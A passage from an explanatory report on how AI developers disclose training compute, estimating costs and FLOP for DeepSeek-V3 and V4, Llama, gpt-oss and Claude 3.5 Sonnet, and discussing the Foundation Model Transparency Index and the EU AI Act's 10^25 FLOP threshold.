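Denain and Wu of Epoch AI found that final runs took much smaller shares of research computing spending: 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The spending totals for Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, came from documents they filed before listing their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from FLOP, and matched each period of spending to models released about three months later. The OpenAI figure came from an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about $500 million out of $5 billion in 2024.

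These percentages are less precise than they look. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up a large part of MiniMax's total, and training it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million (a 90% interval). Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a range of 6 to 24%. Z.ai's spending figure includes only computing it bought from other companies. If it also did research on its own machines, the true share is below 12.3%.

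The Allen Institute's share for final runs is much higher mainly because its figures cover less. Morrison and colleagues counted only the experiments behind one series of models, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research computing, including basic research, synthetic data and models it never released. The Allen Institute also classed six unreleased models as final runs, and moving them to development would lower the share from 67% to about 60%. Measuring in dollars also makes experiments look larger than measuring in energy does, because a company pays for chips even while they sit idle between runs.

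The last column below shows what V3 would have cost in total if each share applied to it. The range is wide, and DeepSeek has not published a share of its own.

| Source | Final run as a share of the total | Implied total for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues, energy | 67% | $8 million |
| Lambert's guess, pre-training compute | 20 to 33% | $17 to 28 million |
| Denain and Wu, MiniMax spending | 22.6% | $25 million |
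| Denain and Wu, Z.ai spending | 12.3% | $45 million |
| Denain and Wu, OpenAI spending | 9.6% | $58 million |

The three company shares probably overstate the cost of V3 alone, since they spread a whole company's research over the few models it released. None of the totals includes salaries. Lambert put DeepSeek's full annual costs, including staff, at closer to $500 million, though there is considerable uncertainty about costs in China.

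The missing experiments do not make the comparison with Meta unfair, because Meta's GPU-hours leave them out too. Despite his criticism, Lambert considered the final run a very useful measure of how efficiently a model learns. The comparison should use only Llama 3.1 405B, which took 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3. Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* instead used the 39.3 million GPU-hours for all three Llama 3.1 models, a ratio of 14.

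### Teacher models

The totals for Llama 4 and V3 also leave out the computing used to train their teacher models. If Meta trained Behemoth, Llama 4's teacher, on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 390 teraFLOP/s per chip that Meta reported, that would take about 37 million GPU-hours, five times the total for Scout and Maverick combined.

V3's teacher, a model from the R1 series, was probably a much smaller omission. The reasoning training for the released R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3, and the teacher may have needed a similar amount. If the teacher was built on an older base model, the table also leaves out that model's pre-training, although DeepSeek may have trained it for other reasons. DeepSeek used the teacher during post-training, so leaving it out does not affect the comparison of V3's pre-training with Llama 3.1 405B's.

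## How disclosure differs between open-weight and closed developers

OpenAI published an estimate of GPT-3's training compute in 2020, but its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) leaves out the model's training compute, along with its size, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI gave these reasons for all these omissions together and did not explain how disclosing a compute total in particular would help a competitor or cause harm. It planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

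Compute is nevertheless central to the report's main technical result. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its final error from much smaller models by fitting a curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the error, C is the training compute, and c is the error that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. But OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 on its graphs and plotted the other models as fractions of it, so readers can see how well the method worked but not how much compute any of the runs used.

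### Partial figures from closed developers

Since then, the heads of two closed developers have given rough costs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at an event in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. He did not say whether this covered only the final training run or also the research before it. He also did not give the chip type or hourly price, which are needed to convert the cost to FLOP.

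Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was slightly more specific. In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he put the cost of training the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model at a few tens of millions of dollars but declined to give an exact number. He also wrote that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training, which would rule out a larger teacher model like Llama 4's Behemoth.

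Amodei used the figure to argue that V3 fitted an existing trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, so he expected an equally good model to cost a quarter to a third as much by then. He judged V3 somewhat weaker than Sonnet, which he counted as roughly halving the expected cost again. By this reasoning, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet even without a breakthrough.

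Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, which fits "a few tens of millions", but so do quite different ratios. Sonnet would have cost about four times as much as V3 at $20 million, and about eleven times as much at $60 million. The rate of decline and V3's shortfall in quality were also Amodei's own estimates. He was arguing for strict controls on chip exports to China, and a large Chinese lead in efficiency would have complicated that case.

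### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI has disclosed more about models whose weights it releases. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two mixture-of-experts models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. The smaller, with 3.6 billion active parameters, took almost ten times fewer. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, the larger run would have cost $4.2 million.

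OpenAI described the training data only as "trillions of tokens", which makes its figure of 2.1 million H100-hours hard to check. At 15 to 35% utilisation, those hours would provide 1.1 to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough by the standard formula to train the larger model on 36 to 85 trillion tokens. If OpenAI used only 15 trillion, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, utilisation would have been about 6%.

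Several explanations are possible. OpenAI may have trained on far more text than DeepSeek did, or its chips may have run inefficiently, which is plausible for a model with so few active parameters. The hours may also include post-training. OpenAI put the figure in its section on pre-training but described it as the time the "training run" took to complete. Post-training could be substantial, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for its closed o3 model.

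The distinction between open-weight and closed applies to models rather than companies. OpenAI, whose gpt-oss models are open-weight, develops both kinds, and so does the French company Mistral.

### DeepSeek after V3

A developer can release a model's weights and still say little about compute, as DeepSeek did with its later models. *DeepSeek-V4*, a technical report published in April, describes two of them (DeepSeek, 2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. The report does not give GPU-hours, cluster size or training cost. DeepSeek tested one piece of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but did not say which chips it used to train the models.

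The table compares what developers' own documents gave for six models.

| Model | Weights | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chip type | GPU-hours | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | No | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
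| gpt-oss-120b | Open | Yes | "Trillions" | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

An outsider can still estimate V4's pre-training compute. The standard formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro, nearly three times V3's total, and 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash. If DeepSeek's chips ran as fast as they did for V3, V4-Pro would have taken about 8 million GPU-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. V3's published hours allowed a check against other companies' measurements, but no such check is possible for V4.

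*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026), published in September 2026, also gives the number of training tokens (45 trillion) and the active parameters, but its accounts of pre-training and post-training include no GPU-hours or cost. The model has two active parameter counts, and the larger (16 billion) probably applies to pre-training, because the model has to make a prediction at every position in the text. That would put pre-training at about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

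These estimates also cover less of the total now, because post-training has grown. Post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours for V3. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then used on-policy distillation to train a single model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. In this stage, the single model generates an answer and is trained to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigns to each possible next token.

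V4.1-Flash had more than 40 teacher models, some of them from different stages of development. DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning several times, merging the results of earlier runs to start new ones. Its graphs show performance rising with the number of training steps, but not how much chip time each step took.

Even a complete count of GPU-hours would leave out some of this work. To train models to act as agents, DeepSeek runs them in sandboxes, isolated environments where a model can execute code and use software. Training V4.1-Flash required millions of sandboxes at once, running on machines outside the pool of training GPUs. DeepSeek fits somewhat more than 2,500 sandboxes on a server, so each million would take up to 400 servers.

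### Why developers publish or withhold compute

Releasing a model's weights already reveals its size, so disclosing compute gives away less. If the developer also publishes the number of training tokens, outsiders can estimate the training FLOP even without a published total. This helps explain why open-weight developers publish more than closed ones, but not which figures they choose. OpenAI published GPU-hours for gpt-oss but no usable token count, while DeepSeek published a token count for V4 but no GPU-hours.

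Another explanation is that developers publish low figures to advertise their efficiency. This fits DeepSeek, which presented V3's cost table as evidence that the model was cheap to train. It fits Meta less well, because Meta first published GPU-hours as part of a carbon estimate, and the total for Llama 3.1 405B was very large.

It also doesn't explain why DeepSeek stopped. V4-Flash took about a quarter less pre-training compute than V3 by the standard formula, but DeepSeek found that it outperformed V3.2, an updated version of V3, on most tests of the base models. That would have made an impressive cost figure, but DeepSeek instead promoted how little compute V4 needs to run. With a million-token context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token that V3.2 does.

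The best-supported explanation for why closed developers withhold training details is that they are protecting trade secrets, because OpenAI itself cited competition. The gpt-oss model card fits this explanation, since OpenAI gave exact parameter counts, which anyone can get from the weights, but was vague about the amount of training data, which the weights don't reveal. The evidence is weaker for compute, because OpenAI published a figure of 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss. However, that run was probably much smaller than those for its best closed models, so competitors could learn little about those models from the figure.

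DeepSeek may also have left the chips used for V4 out of its report to avoid more questions from American officials and legislators. After it published V3's figures, they took a close interest in which chips it had and how it got them. This is speculation, as DeepSeek gave no reason for the omission.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compares companies more systematically. It scores 13 of them on 100 indicators, and a company either gets the point for an indicator or does not. Seven of the indicators cover the computing, energy and emissions of training. Meta's results for Llama 4, from Stanford CRFM, show how strict they are:

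| Indicator | Meta's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the final run | 0 | GPU-hours, not FLOP |
| Compute including experiments | 0 | No total in FLOP |
| Duration of training | 0 | No calendar time |
| Type and number of chips | 0 | No number of chips |
| Owner of the computing | 1 | Meta's own clusters |
| Energy | 0 | Watts per chip, not total energy |
| Carbon emissions | 1 | 1,999 tonnes |

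The first indicator requires the developer to report total training FLOP to one significant figure, covering every stage of training, and to describe how it measured the total. DeepSeek's table for R1 would not earn the point either, because it gives only GPU-hours and dollars.

The Index gives no point for a figure that readers have to calculate, even if the calculation is easy. Meta got no point for energy, although it published the GPU-hours (7.38 million) and the power of each chip (700 watts), which multiply to about 5,200 megawatt-hours. A low score can therefore mean that a company reported the information in the wrong unit rather than withholding it.

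Closed developers did no better on the environmental indicators. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists ten companies that disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water use. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also DeepSeek. The institute concluded that openness does not guarantee transparency, and called both DeepSeek and Meta "quite opaque".

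Some disclosures have also become less informative. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. The paper also counts Meta's disclosure about its chips as a step backwards, because Meta had given a figure of 16,000 A100s in 2024. However, that figure may have described a whole cluster, since 16,000 chips could have pre-trained all four sizes of Llama 2 in about nine days.

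The Index assesses one main model for each company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI, so the H100-hours for gpt-oss do not count toward OpenAI's score. It lists R1 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's score does not reflect the change with V4. The Index's team prepared the reports on DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models because neither company submitted its own.

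### The European threshold

The lack of a compute figure for V4-Pro has a practical consequence in the European Union. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the line and V3 is well below it. V4-Pro's pre-training comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, only 3% short:

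6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Small omissions from the estimate could be enough to put V4-Pro over the threshold. The formula leaves out attention, which added 2 to 4% for Beam and Llama 3.1 405B. Post-training alone could also be enough. On-policy distillation with a teacher the same size as the student takes about 10 FLOP per active parameter for each token, the same as reinforcement learning, with the teacher replacing the reference copy. At that rate, about 600 billion tokens would take V4-Pro over the threshold, which is less than 2% of the number used in pre-training.

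R1's reasoning training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's training. Adding a similar share of FLOP would put V4-Pro above the threshold.

The answer also depends on which training the Commission counts. Its guidelines include post-training but exclude the training of "parent" models. DeepSeek's specialists might qualify as parents, which would exclude their reinforcement learning, but there is a good case for counting it because DeepSeek trained them only as a step towards V4. The Commission also accepts a 30% margin of error, and the estimate is so close to the threshold that DeepSeek could reasonably arrive at a total on either side.

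Developers do not have to publish that total. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a documentation form with an entry for training compute, meant for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which can request it. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing such information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta declined. European regulators may therefore be able to obtain unpublished compute figures for closed models.

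DeepSeek's (2026) public model card for V4 has headings that closely resemble those of the EU form. It covers the architecture, size, licence, intended uses and data, but has no entry for training compute, training time or energy. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from having to prepare technical documentation for regulators, unless they pose systemic risk. V4 has the permissive MIT licence, so if V4-Pro's total training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek may not have to document it for regulators.
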